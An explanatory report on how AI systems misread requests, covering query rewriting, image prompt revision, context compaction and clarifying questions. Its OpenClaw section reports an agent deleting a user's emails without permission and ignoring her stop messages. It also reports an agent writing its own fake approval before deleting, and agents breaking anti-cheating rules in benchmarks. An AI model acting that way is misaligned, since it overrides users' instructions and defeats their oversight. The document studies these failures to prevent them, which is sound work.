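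Refusing is right when the possible harm is serious and nothing in the context supports a harmless reading. Even then, the model can word the refusal so that the user can spot an error. If it replies "I can't help you buy oxycontin, an opioid, without a prescription" rather than "I can't help with that", the patient can see what went wrong. Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which people found brief denials more frustrating and less useful than informative ones. In their own test of 16 models on harmful requests, most models justified refusals on ethical grounds, which blames the user. After a conversion error, such a refusal would criticise the user for words they never said, so a neutral description of the received request is better.

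Repeating the request in a refusal does not always reveal a misunderstanding. If the assistant speaks its reply, "oxycontin" may sound so much like "oxiconazole" that the patient doesn't notice the difference, so it should add "an opioid". Translation can also hide an error. If a service translates a health worker's Hindi job title, "ASHA", as "hope" and then translates the refusal back into Hindi, "hope" may become "asha" again. She would see the word she used and couldn't tell that the model had misunderstood it. Also showing her the English text, or explaining the word in the reply, would make the mistake easier to find.

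## Search and image systems that rewrite the user's words

Many search engines and image generators deliberately reword requests, because people often leave out useful details and a fuller version usually gets better results. But the rewriting program has to guess those details, and a wrong guess is easy to miss because the new request reads as well as the old one.

*WeFair* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a rewriter for short-video search in WeChat, a Chinese messaging app. In one case, someone who had been watching employers' hiring notices searched for "Hangzhou Foreign Languages School". The rewriter added "recruitment", and its top three results included a teacher recruitment notice. A comparison system's top three included exam results and enrolment advice. Ren and colleagues inferred from the viewing history that the person wanted the school's job openings, so even this success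 depends on a guess about intent.

### Three ways to rewrite "crepe cake"

Suppose someone searches for "crepe cake". Their recent searches were for videos of people eating cake, but their older history includes recipe tutorials. Ren and colleagues use this case to separate three outcomes:

| Rewritten search | Does the history support it? | Does it fit the current need? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
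| Crepe cake eating videos | Yes | Yes | Useful addition |
| How to make crepe cake | Yes | No | Change of task |
| Dairy-free crepe cake recipe | No | No | Invented requirement |

"Intent drift" is when a rewrite changes the user's task, and "hallucination" is when it invents a requirement. Drift is harder to catch because the user's history contains some evidence for the changed task. A program that only checked whether the history mentioned recipes would accept the rewrite "how to make crepe cake".

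Ren and colleagues put each bad rewrite in only one category. The dairy-free recipe also changes the task, but they count it only as an invention, so their drift rate somewhat understates how often rewrites change the task.

A rewriter trained on what people watch can drift from what the user meant. If recipe videos hold people's attention, the rewriter may learn to steer searches towards recipes, even for someone who wanted something else.

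### Training a rewriter to stay faithful

Ren and colleagues used people's own corrections to reduce drift. They looked through four weeks of search logs for pairs of searches in which the person clicked on nothing after the first, then watched a video for more than ten seconds after the second. The second search is often a clearer version of the first. Simple rules removed about half of these pairs. Language models then rejected about two thirds of the rest because the second search changed the subject, added nothing useful or added something the history didn't support, which left 138,000 corrections.

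Ren and colleagues also collected 461,000 searches to teach the model when to leave a search unchanged. Some had already led the person to a video they watched, and others were followed by a search that added a detail the history didn't support.

The training had three stages:

1. The model learned to predict searches from people's histories, then to reproduce their corrections or leave a search unchanged.
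2. It learned to prefer rewrites that found videos the person went on to watch over rewrites that found none of them.
3. It wrote 32 answers to each search and earned a reward only for an exact match with the right answer. Matching the person's own correction earned 2 points, correctly leaving a search alone earned 0.5, and anything else earned 0.

The rewards differ, with 2 points for a correct rewrite and 0.5 for correctly leaving a search alone, because leaving a search alone is much easier than guessing someone's exact words. The finished model guesses them for about a quarter of the searches that need rewriting. If a search is equally likely to need rewriting or not, a rewrite earns ½ × ¼ × 2 = 0.25 points on average, and leaving the search alone earns ½ × 0.5 = 0.25. With equal rewards, the model would probably learn to leave searches alone far too often.

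Exact matching gives no credit for a good rewrite in different words, but more lenient rules did worse. In a version without the second stage, Ren and colleagues added a bonus for rewrites that another model judged faithful. Overall accuracy fell from 70.4% to 48.6%, and the share of searches correctly left alone fell from 55% to 14%. They attribute this to less reliable rewards. Another likely reason is that the bonus applied only to rewrites, so rewriting a search could bring more reward than leaving it alone.

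### How well WeFair works

Ren and colleagues tested the rewriters on 19,696 searches from the three days after the training period. WeChat now uses WeFair-2B, which replaced its earlier rewriter, WeWrite. Gemini 3.1 Pro is a much larger general-purpose model from Google.

| | WeFair-2B | WeWrite-2B | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Searches that needed rewriting** | | | |
| Faithful rewrite | 83.95% | 68.58% | 70.37% |
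| Change of task | 5.36% | 16.45% | 4.16% |
| Invented detail | 2.43% | 6.39% | 0.78% |
| **Searches to leave alone** | | | |
| Left alone | 53.35% | 10.04% | 54.02% |
| **Overall accuracy** | 72.81% | 47.28% | 64.42% |

WeFair changed the task about a third as often as WeWrite. Gemini changed it even less often, partly because it attempted fewer rewrites. Among attempted rewrites, the rates were almost the same, at 5.7% for WeFair and 5.4% for Gemini.

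WeFair's main weakness is that it rewrote 47% of the test searches that needed no change. The rates for changed tasks and invented details don't include any errors in those rewrites. However, the test seems to contain unusually hard cases. In live use WeFair rewrites 42% of all searches, so it must leave ordinary searches alone more often than the test suggests.

WeChat also limits the damage by keeping the original search. The rewrite brings in extra videos, and the ranking then uses a weighted sum:

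relevance = a × (match with the original search) + b × (match with the rewrite)

If the model assigns a probability above 6% to leaving the search unchanged, the ranking uses only the original search.

This protection doesn't always work. One person searched for "education account" after looking for a particular city's education bureau. WeFair's rewrite, "Education Bureau video account", added a correct detail but left out the city. The comparison system ranked videos from the right account first and second, but with WeFair the account was missing from the top six results.

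In a ten-day live trial of WeFair against WeWrite, the click rate rose by 2.95% in relative terms, and the rate at which people watched a video for more than ten seconds rose by 2.59%. People also reworded their searches 2.35% less often. This drop in rewording is the best sign that WeFair preserved intent, because a rewriter could also raise clicks and viewing by drifting towards engaging videos.

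### The housing fund question

AI agents that answer questions from documents often write their own searches, so they can drift from the user's question at every step. In *Fishing for Answers*, Lin, Su and colleagues (2025) tested such an agent on 1,000 questions about government documents. One user had left a company three years earlier and asked whether they could still recover their housing fund contributions. (In China, employers and workers both pay into this fund.) The agent searched for "housing fund withdrawal time limit regulations", then for the withdrawal conditions that apply to employees who have resigned.

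The user wanted to recover housing fund contributions from a former employer, but the new searches were about withdrawing money from the fund. This changes the task, as in the crepe cake recipe example. The change would be easy to miss because the new searches still mentioned the housing fund, the lost job and the concern about time.

Compared with a single search in the user's own words, the agent's searches raised the score on the hardest of four groups of questions from 70.0 to 80.5 out of 100, but lowered it on the easiest from 89.5 to 86.5. When Lin and colleagues had the system also search with the user's exact question at the first step, the score rose to 82.5 on the hardest group and 90.0 on the easiest. The extra search also found more passages, so avoiding drift from the user's question may not explain the whole gain.

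WeChat also takes the precaution of keeping the user's words, as did ASHABot, which sent the model both the Hindi question and the English translation. Keeping them is easier in search than when a summary replaces a session's history to save space, because a search query is short.

### Can a model tell whether a rewrite is faithful?

Lee, Jeong and Hwang (2025), in *From Token to Action*, found much less drift. Their system could reword a search or reorder its results for up to 16 steps. GPT-4o-mini scored how well each rewritten search preserved the intent of the original, from 0 to 1. The average score fell from 0.98 at the first step to 0.91 at the sixteenth.

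GPT-4o-mini did not write the rewrites it scored, but Lee and colleagues don't report checking its scores against human ones. They told the model to base its scores on how similar the two searches were. Such a score can miss a dropped "not", and it could also miss the change of task in the housing fund searches, which had a lot in common with the original question.

The average could also hide serious failures. A score of 0.91 could mean that every rewrite was slightly off, or that 91% were perfect and 9% lost the intent completely.

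The questions in this test were also more specific than "crepe cake". One gave the width, weights and speed needed to calculate how fast a door would swing after a metal ball hit it. Lee and colleagues' system kept all these details. A competing system shortened the question to "Calculate angular speed after a collision using conservation of angular momentum", which left out the door and every number.

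The search results are better evidence that the rewrites were useful. On average, the results improved with each step when measured against documents already known to be relevant to the original question. That would be unlikely if most rewrites had lost the user's intent. But the system kept its earlier results when it added new ones, so a bad rewrite did limited harm.

Ren and colleagues' scoring of WeFair is more convincing because the model that judged the rewrites had access to what each person searched for and did next. Its judgments matched those of human reviewers on 96.6% of 500 responses. But those responses all came from Gemini, which seldom changed the task. At Gemini's rate, a random sample of 500 would contain only about 13 such changes, so high overall agreement is little evidence of how well the judge detects them.

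A model's scores are useful for comparing rewriters over thousands of searches, especially when users' later behaviour suggests what they wanted. The scores are much weaker evidence that a particular rewrite is faithful. The user can judge that better, but only if the system shows them the rewrite.

### Seeing, editing and switching off the rewrite

OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3 was an early example of a visible rewrite. On Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, a language model expanded every request and the response included the result as a "revised prompt", according to Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*. "Watercolor painting of the Seattle skyline" became a paragraph with a setting sun, the Space Needle and a snow-covered Mount Rainier. The rewrite also added safety guidance, and rewording can change whether a model refuses. Developers could read the revised prompt but could not customise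 the rewriting or switch it off. Microsoft retired the model in March 2026.

In OpenAI's current image tool, a chat model automatically revises the user's request, and the response includes the revised version. In OpenAI's example, the user asks for a "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf". The revision puts the scarf on the otter, although the user could have meant the cat.

The tool's documentation lists no setting for turning off the revision, but developers can bypass the chat model by sending a prompt directly to the image model. xAI, the maker of Grok, likewise recommends the direct route to developers who already have an exact prompt. Even then, the image may not match the request exactly: OpenAI's image models plan before they draw, and the company warns that more planning can "introduce unwanted changes". Developers can lower the planning level, which is high by default.

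Imagen, Google's image generator, gave developers more control over prompt rewriting, according to Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter*. The rewriter was on by default, but developers could switch it off. They could also use a web page to expand a prompt and edit the result before making the image. Developers who called Imagen from their own software got the rewritten prompt back only if the original had fewer than 30 words. These controls may no longer be available, since Google closed the service in June 2026, according to a software library's notes on cljdoc.

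A revised prompt that arrives with the finished image can help explain a mistake but not prevent it. It goes to the developer's software, so the user sees it only if the app displays it.

OpenAI's document search has an option to rewrite the user's query, and it returns the rewritten query with the results. One of OpenAI's examples shortens "What are the safety regulations for transporting hazardous materials?" to "safety regulations for hazardous materials". This drops "transporting", so rules about storage would fit just as well.

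In an example from Cloudflare, an internet services company, the rewrite adds details instead. A user asks how to fix an API call (a request from one program to another) that keeps failing, and the rewrite lists possible causes such as authentication and rate limits. These extra words may help find the right page, but they would be misleading if an answering model took them as facts from the user. Cloudflare also documents a more cautious design that leaves the first message unchanged and rewrites only follow-ups. A follow-up such as "tell me more about that" needs rewriting because it makes no sense as a search without the earlier messages.

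Research assistants give users more chance to step in. According to OpenAI's developer guide, ChatGPT's deep research starts with a model that asks clarifying questions, then expands the request into a detailed prompt and passes it to a research model. Developers who use the research models directly don't get the first two steps unless they add them. OpenAI's sample instructions tell the rewriter to keep every detail from the user and not to invent missing ones. For example, if someone asks for research on surfboards without giving a budget, the prompt should leave the price open instead of assuming a limit.

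According to OpenAI's newer user guide, *Deep research in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT now proposes a research plan that the user can edit before the work begins, and the user can interrupt later to change the focus. Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps* describes a similar "Edit plan" button. A plan may not contain the full rewritten prompt, but it can show that the task has changed. If the person with the housing fund question saw "withdrawal conditions" in the plan, they could correct it before the research started.

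## The OpenClaw inbox and instructions lost in summaries

Compaction, which replaces an AI agent's long history with a summary, can lose a user's instructions altogether. In February 2026 it apparently led an agent to start deleting a researcher's email without her permission.

### What happened to the inbox

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, works on making AI systems do what people intend. She had been testing OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that takes instructions by chat and can manage a person's email. It had sorted a small "toy" inbox for weeks without trouble, so she gave it her real one. According to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduces, she told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to".

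According to Yue, the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which dropped her instruction. The agent began moving old emails to the trash in bulk. One of its commands included the note "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", with an exception for emails on a keep list. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" a minute later, and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent continued until she ran to the Mac mini hosting it and shut down its processes.

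Reports differ on how many emails she lost. The agent told her afterwards that it had "bulk-trashed and archived hundreds of emails", according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. Dataconomy reports over 200. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes Kate Crawford, a professor, as saying that it deleted the "entire inbox". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails. The agent's figure includes archived emails, which still exist, and people can usually restore emails from the trash for a while.

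The explanation of the cause also comes from Yue, and none of these reports quotes the summary that would confirm it. When she asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, it answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This doesn't contradict her account, because her question had just repeated the instruction. But she wasn't sure that compaction was the only cause. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had earlier removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, and that she told a reader she might have missed something.

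Losing the first instruction can't explain why the agent ignored the later ones, which Yue sent while it was already deleting. Her messages may have waited in a queue while the agent was busy. In Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, readers point out that OpenClaw has a built-in command, a plain "stop". Yue's messages contained other words too, so the software may also have failed to recognise them as that command.

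### How compaction works

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The user's messages take up some of the window, but so does every email or file the agent opens. Compaction usually follows these steps:

1. The agent's software keeps track of how long the session's history has become.
2. When the history reaches a set share of the window, the software sends it to a language model and asks for a summary.
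3. The model writes a summary, often only a few hundred tokens long.
4. The software puts the summary in place of the older history, and the agent continues from there.

In symbols, compaction starts when

ℓ(H) ≥ α × L

where ℓ(H) is the length of the history, L is the size of the window and α is the chosen share. With a window of 128,000 tokens and α at 0.8, that happens at about 102,000 tokens.

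According to OpenClaw's documentation, the most recent messages stay unchanged and the full history remains on disk. But the model sees only the summary and the recent messages. An agent could search the old history for a forgotten rule, but it wouldn't know from the summary that the rule existed.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, call an instruction like Yue's a side constraint, meaning one that governs how the agent should do a task and continues to apply as the work goes on. Suppose a user asks an agent to email Sarah that they are running late, and from then on to show them every draft before sending it. Telling Sarah is the goal, and showing drafts is the side constraint. The goal makes sense without the constraint, so a summary that leaves the constraint out still reads as complete, which makes the omission a silent error.

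The wording of the summary request can make a model more likely to drop instructions. The request in Anthropic's documentation is for "anything that would be helpful, including the state, next steps, learnings etc." and doesn't mention constraints. OpenClaw's request has a heading for the user's constraints and preferences, but models still leave them out. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) suggest that the model writes down what it needs to continue, and that it can continue without a constraint, though it may then do the task incorrectly.

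Obeying a constraint also leaves little trace in the history. After an agent has read 300 emails and deleted none, the history contains 300 emails and perhaps one sentence with the instruction not to delete them.

### Rebuilding the inbox

Wang and colleagues built a similar inbox to test Yue's explanation. It held 460 emails, or about 157,000 tokens, and the software compacted the history once it passed 100,000. They gave an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, a tool that deleted emails immediately when called. They told the agent to go through the inbox and suggest deletions, but not to act until told. After that, scripted messages told the agent to keep going but never approved a deletion.

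The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions. In one, the summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, and the agent deleted ten. The same kind of change turned a question about recovering housing fund contributions into searches about withdrawing them. When a summary changes the task from suggesting to deleting, the agent can also treat "keep going" as permission to delete rather than a request for more suggestions.

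The agent deleted emails in two of the 25 sessions in which the constraint survived compaction (8%) and in 28 of the 75 in which it was lost (37%). The difference supports Yue's explanation, although the 100 sessions came from only 20 separate summaries, each of which Wang and colleagues continued in five ways.

Repeating the constraint in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In one of the 13, the agent wrote text that looked like the user's approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time, then deleted eight emails. Losing the constraint was a large part of the problem, but the agent sometimes broke the constraint even after it was repeated.

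### How many constraints survive

Wang and colleagues then tested 15 side constraints, such as "Don't open or read any file in the confidential folder". They added each one to the first user message of 150 long sessions, split equally among ordinary chats, tool-using tasks and research tasks. Another model checked whether each summary still contained the constraint, and on average 17% did.

That average includes two simple methods that don't write summaries. One keeps only the last five turns, and the other removes words that a small model considers unimportant. They kept almost none of the constraints. Summaries written by language models kept about 23%, but the results ranged from 0% to 98%:

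| Model | Request for a summary | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Anthropic's | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenClaw's | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Anthropic's | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | OpenClaw's | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

GPT-5.4-mini did much better even though its sessions were about twice as long. OpenClaw's heading for constraints helped a lot with tool use and research, but not with chats. Wang and colleagues made each long chat by joining about 128 real conversations, so the constraint came at the start and the subject kept changing after it. A model might reasonably have assumed that the constraint applied only to the first conversation if it hadn't begun "For the rest of this session".

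Most methods kept a somewhat larger share of the constraints that people had written themselves, but none kept more than 28.6%. Wang and colleagues took these 126 constraints from requests to fix software, together with records of agents doing the work.

In tool-using sessions, the best results were around 90% at 10,000 tokens but fell steadily and substantially as the sessions grew. The summaries hardly grew. With OpenClaw's request, gpt-oss-120b used 533 tokens to summarize a 10,000-token session and 631 to summarize a 100,000-token one, so ten times as much material had to fit into almost the same space. This fits Yue's experience of a method that worked on a toy inbox and failed on a real one.

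Constraints were also more likely to be kept if they came late in a session. In the tool-using sessions, gpt-oss-120b kept 36% of those in the first user message, 57% of those in the middle and 80% of those in the last message before compaction. Wang and colleagues think this is because late constraints are closer to the request for a summary, which comes at the very end. Users normally give constraints at the start of a job, where they are most likely to be lost.

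Stronger wording helped, but most constraints were still lost. In the same sessions, adding "This is an important constraint:" raised the share of constraints that survived from 24.4% to 38.3%, and adding "For the rest of this session" raised it to 36.3%. Using both gave 37.1%. Repeating a constraint also helped, but most of the benefit came from the first ten repetitions. Few users would repeat a constraint ten times, and those who did would still lose many of their constraints.

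### Newer models and real coding sessions

Salle and colleagues tested larger models from early 2026 on tasks that take hours. In one benchmark, ProgramBench, an agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. Three rules against cheating appear once, at the start: the agent must not copy the original program, use the internet or base its work on the original.

On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth left out 1.93 and the thirtieth left out 2.65. Each summary draws on the one before it, so later summaries can't restore a rule once it has been lost. The models differed widely. Over all its summaries, Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. All three left out rules even though the request for a summary specifically asked for constraints that should persist.

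Salle and colleagues also looked at 44 real sessions in which people worked with a coding agent. They found 269 constraints that users had given before compaction, and the next summary kept 81% of them. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 17%, because more than a third of the constraints described features to build, which would count as part of the goal under Wang and colleagues' definition. The summaries lost only 6.2% of those, but they lost 35.9% of the instructions about how to work, such as pausing for review between stages, and 36.8% of the limits on what the agent could change.

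In these tests, agents were not clearly more likely to break a rule when a summary had dropped it. On ProgramBench, agents broke a rule after 0.6% of the summaries that had dropped it and 0.3% of those that had kept it. In the coding sessions, among constraints that became relevant again, agents broke 7 of the 24 that the summary had dropped and 26 of the 137 it had kept (29% against 19%). Each difference could be due to chance. When Claude Opus 4.6 cheated, it usually did so before its first compaction, so compaction can't have caused most of its cheating.

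The result was much clearer in the rebuilt inbox, probably because only the instruction to wait kept the agent from the obvious next step of deleting the emails on its list. An agent that has lost the rule against using the internet may still have no need to use it. A constraint is therefore most dangerous to lose when it forbids what the agent would otherwise do next.

### Why benchmark scores stay high

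Scores alone show little sign of these losses. Salle and colleagues set the software to compact at different points, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 went through about 15 compactions per run at the lowest setting and two at the highest, but its scores hardly changed. Neither did those of Claude Opus 4.6. Both models have context windows of about a million tokens. GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a smaller window, fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 on one benchmark when compaction happened early.

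Summarizing does less harm in benchmarks like these because the goal never changes and the agent saves its work in files. If a summary leaves out a detail of the program, the agent can find it again in the code, but it can't recover an instruction like "don't use the internet" that way. In ordinary use, people also add instructions and change their minds as the work goes on, and often those instructions exist only in the conversation.

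The scoring also hides the problem, because a program that an agent copied from the internet can pass every test of whether it works. Without a penalty for breaking rules, scores stayed within 0.07 of the average for the task, however many compactions there were. When Salle and colleagues gave a score of zero to every run that broke a rule, scores fell to 0.28 below the average in runs with 32 or more compactions. Those runs were also longer, which gave the agents more time to break a rule, so compaction may not be responsible for the whole decline.

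### Keeping constraints in a separate list

The simplest remedy is to ask the model more firmly to keep constraints. Wang and colleagues extended Anthropic's request with an instruction to preserve every constraint that should govern later responses. In the chats, this instruction raised the share of constraints that survived from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

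Storing the constraints outside the summary worked much better. In this design, a small language model reads each user message as it arrives, decides whether it contains an instruction that should last, and if so, adds the instruction to a list as a single sentence. The software never summarises the list, and after each compaction it places the whole list after the new summary.

This kept 93.7% of the constraints in tool-using sessions, 95.1% in research sessions and 90.3% in chats. Wang and colleagues tested whether the agent obeyed a constraint by having it choose between two responses, one of which broke the constraint. It chose correctly about 54% of the time after ordinary compaction, little better than guessing, and 93–96% of the time with the list.

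The list even did better than leaving the session uncompacted. With the full history in context, including the constraint in the first message, the agent chose correctly only 59–71% of the time. A rule can lose its effect when 100,000 tokens follow it, so part of the list's benefit comes from moving the rule to the end.

Users can do something similar by hand if their agent has a file of standing instructions that survives compaction. OpenClaw has one called MEMORY.md. Yue's original instruction was only in the chat, according to Tom's Hardware. After the incident, her agent recorded a rule in MEMORY.md to show its plan and get approval before acting.

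### Finding, ending and enforcing constraints

A separate list protects only the constraints that get onto it. Wang and colleagues' small model did worst with constraints on actions, such as not sending emails, and caught 88.2% of them. If a user gives five such constraints and the model has an 88.2% chance of catching each one, it will catch all five about 53% of the time (0.882⁵).

The small model might not have caught Yue's instruction. It has to leave out any instruction that belongs only to the current task, or that might not still apply if the user raised an unrelated subject several messages later. "Don't action until I tell you to" was about one job in one inbox, so the model could easily have treated it as part of the current task. The constraints in the main tests were easier to recognise because they began with "For the rest of this session". Wang and colleagues repeated the constraint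 by hand in the rebuilt inbox, so their results don't show whether the small model would have found it.

Loosening the test would catch more constraints, but it would also add instructions that were never meant to last. If "keep it under 100 words" was about one email, it shouldn't shorten a report the next day.

Wang and colleagues define a side constraint as lasting until the user changes or withdraws it, or until its scope runs out, but their software only adds to the list. Suppose Yue had read the suggestions and replied, "Fine, delete the newsletters." The list would still contain the instruction not to act, so the agent would have to work out that she had now given permission to delete the newsletters but nothing else. Another compaction might remove her permission and keep the old instruction. The agent would then stop when it should continue, which is safer than deleting too much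 but still not what she wanted.

Yue's "be proactive" instructions had the same problem. They were in files that survive compaction, and she couldn't be sure she had removed them all. Keeping the user's exact words and the date with each entry would make old instructions easier to judge, and showing users the list would let them delete outdated ones.

Finally, the agent has to obey what is on the list. In 13 of the 100 rebuilt sessions, it deleted emails even though the constraint was in the message it had just received. Software can enforce some rules itself, for example with a delete tool that won't run until the user confirms. The confirmation has to go directly from the user to the tool, since otherwise the agent could write its own approval. Such a control would have protected Yue's inbox whatever the summary left out, but it can't enforce a constraint like "use the primary source, not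 a secondary one", which depends on the agent's judgement each time.

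## Asking the user instead of guessing

A model that isn't sure what the user meant can act on its best guess or ask a question. The better choice depends on the chance that the guess is wrong (p), the cost of a wrong action (L) and the cost of asking (q), which covers the delay and the annoyance to the user. Acting on the guess costs p × L on average. If the user's answer would settle the matter, asking costs q and nothing more. The model should therefore ask when

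p × L > q

In the mailbox example, the chance that the user wanted to keep her drafts from May was 4.7%. Suppose asking a question does 1 unit of harm and deleting the drafts by mistake does 100. Going ahead does 4.7 units of harm on average, more than asking, so the assistant should ask first. If the chance of error is the same for a request to play a song, and playing the wrong song does 2 units of harm, going ahead does about 0.09 on average, so the assistant should play the song without asking.

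Asking is better than guessing when the chance of error exceeds q / L, which is 1% for the deletion and 50% for the song. Because these thresholds are so far apart, a rough estimate of the chance of error is often enough, as long as the assistant knows how bad an error would be.

The user's answer may go through the same recogniser, so it can also come out wrong. If a chance of error r remains after the answer, asking is worth it only when (p − r) × L > q. With r at 4%, asking before the deletion would reduce the expected loss by only 0.7, which is less than the loss of 1 from asking. An assistant can also make the error less harmful. If it moves the drafts to a folder from which the user can restore them, a mistake might mean a loss of 5 instead of 100, and the expected loss from going ahead would be only about 0.24.

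### How people decide whether to ask

People seem to follow a similar rule, though less strictly. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) had 125 people choose replies to questions such as "What drinks do you have?" The bar had four drinks or eight, and the customer either clearly preferred one kind of drink or was equally likely to want a cocktail or a soft drink. With eight drinks, people asked what the customer wanted more often when the preference was unclear. With four, uncertainty about the preference made no clear difference to how often they asked, but it led more of them to list all the drinks.

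Tsvilodub and colleagues explain these choices with expected regret. Regret is how much worse an action turns out than the best action for what the other person wanted, and expected regret is its average over everything they might have wanted. For a choice between two actions, this is close to the cost rule, but it also covers an assistant that does nothing. Suppose leaving the drafts alone has a regret of 3 if the user wanted them gone. Deleting them has an expected regret of 4.7, and leaving them about 2.9 (0.953 × 3). Leaving them is the better guess, but asking a question, with a penalty of 1, is better than either.

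In the fitted model, the chance of asking rises smoothly with the expected regret of the best available reply:

P(ask) = 1 / (1 + e^(−3.6 × (regret − 0.18)))

On this scale, a perfect reply is worth 1. When the customer's wishes were unclear, the estimated regret was 0.32 with eight drinks, which gives a 62% chance of asking, and 0.11 with four, which gives a 44% chance. If people strictly followed a rule of asking only when the regret outweighed the burden of asking, everyone would ask with eight drinks and nobody would with four.

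A second experiment, with about 120 people, used instructions such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" People rated how likely they were to ask which cabinet, on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding a second cabinet raised the rating by about 20 points, but adding a third made no further difference. People were also more inclined to ask when they risked a serious mistake, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer, but this raised the rating by only about 4 points.

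That is a surprisingly small effect for such a large difference in how serious a mistake would be. One reason may be that with two cabinets a guess is wrong half the time, which is enough to justify a quick question even when a mistake hardly matters. The experiment didn't include small chances of error like the 4.7% in the mailbox case, where the seriousness of a mistake should determine whether to ask. It also didn't vary how burdensome it was to ask.

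### Asking for only the unclear words

During a recorded meeting, someone said "leave out the number buttons I guess". A speech recogniser using a distant microphone transcribed this as "We have the number buttons, I guess", which reversed the speaker's point without any obvious sign of an error. Parashar and colleagues built a system called PARDON that marked "We have" as doubtful, asked "What did you say before 'the number'?" and replaced the words with "Leave out".

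PARDON works alongside the recogniser while the person is speaking:

1. For each word in the transcript, a small scoring model estimates whether a clearer repetition would correct an error there.
2. When a stretch of words scores high enough, the system asks the speaker to repeat it, quoting up to two words on either side.
3. The same recogniser transcribes the reply.
4. A language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, uses the reply to rewrite the marked stretch, and the software leaves every other word as it was.

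The last step keeps the language model from changing correct words elsewhere in the transcript, as the model Kudryavtsev and colleagues tested sometimes did.

To train the scoring model, Parashar and colleagues used conversations recorded by two microphones, one across the room and one worn by the speaker. The same recogniser transcribed both recordings. Where the transcripts differed, better sound would have changed the result, so the researchers labelled those words as worth repeating. The scoring model learned to predict the labels from the distant recording alone, because in real use there is no clean recording.

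Comparing the recogniser's transcript with a human's would have been simpler, but it would have taught the system to ask pointless questions. If a recogniser confuses two words that sound the same, it will probably confuse them again when the speaker repeats them clearly. Comparing the paired recordings excludes such errors because the recogniser makes them in both.

The two transcripts can sometimes be lined up in more than one way. If the clean one contains "that that is" and the noisy one "that is", either "that" could be the missing word. The researchers used a pair hidden Markov model to estimate how likely each alignment was and divide the label between the possible positions.

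For each word, the scoring model estimates the chance e that repetition would fix an error at or just before it, the chance d that the error consists of missing words, and the number n of words missing. The expected number of corrections is

m = e × [(1 − d) + d × n]

PARDON asks about a stretch of words when the corrections it expects, minus a penalty for each word the speaker has to repeat, are at least the penalty for interrupting. Suppose three words have expected corrections of 0.9, 1.2 and 0.8, for a total of 2.9. If the penalty is 0.4 per repeated word, the gain is 2.9 − (3 × 0.4) = 1.7. PARDON would therefore ask if the penalty for interrupting is 1.

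This applies the cost rule but treats every wrong word as equally harmful, so a lost "um" counts as much as a lost "don't". For an assistant that acts on requests, it would make sense to give more weight to errors in negations, numbers and names, which did the most harm in the test by Wang and colleagues.

### How well PARDON works

Parashar and colleagues tested the scoring model on two sets of meetings and two sets of dinner parties. They compared it with five other ways of finding errors, setting each so that 70% of the words it flagged were errors that better audio would fix. The table shows the share of those errors each method found.

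| Recordings | PARDON | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| AMI (meetings) | 32.5% | 25.3% |
| NOTSOFAR-1 (meetings) | 39.4% | 25.9% |
| CHiME-6 (dinner parties) | 49.4% | 44.4% |
| DiPCo (dinner parties) | 10.0% | 11.0% |

PARDON got its best result on NOTSOFAR-1, where it found 52% more errors than the next method. But it still missed more than half the errors in every set. It did worst on DiPCo, which had only 0.7 hours of training speech. A version trained on the 28.5 hours from CHiME-6 found 24.4% of the errors in DiPCo.

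Asking the speaker to repeat the flagged words reduced word errors by up to 24%. On AMI, the reduction was 23% when a clear synthetic voice gave the replies, and 16% when the replies were recordings of the same stretch of speech from the speaker's own microphone, which also picked up hesitations and other people. The word error rate on AMI started at 30%, so even the larger reduction leaves it at about 23%.

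These gains required frequent interruptions. Parashar and colleagues measure the burden on the speaker as interruptions per minute plus one twentieth of the words repeated per minute, and the AMI results are for a burden of 6. If each request covers one to six words, that is roughly five interruptions a minute. Few people would accept that in a meeting. During a short command to an assistant, the same system might ask one question or none, which is a much more reasonable burden for getting the command right.

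Some failures occurred when the system processed the speaker's reply. When one speaker repeated "For I yeah the whistle", the recogniser wrote "For hell yeah, the whistle", and the language model kept only "The whistle", as in the original transcript. In another case the recogniser got "subtitles buttons" right in the reply, but the language model left the words out. Unnecessary questions could also do harm. After one such question, the system changed a speaker's "there something like that" to "There's something like that".

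No real person answered any of these questions. A person who hears "What did you say before 'the number'?" may rephrase the whole sentence, add an explanation or forget the exact words. The language model would then have to do more than fill a gap. Parashar and colleagues also warn that people whose accents are rare in the training data may face more interruptions, but they did not measure this.

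### Choosing the question to fit the error

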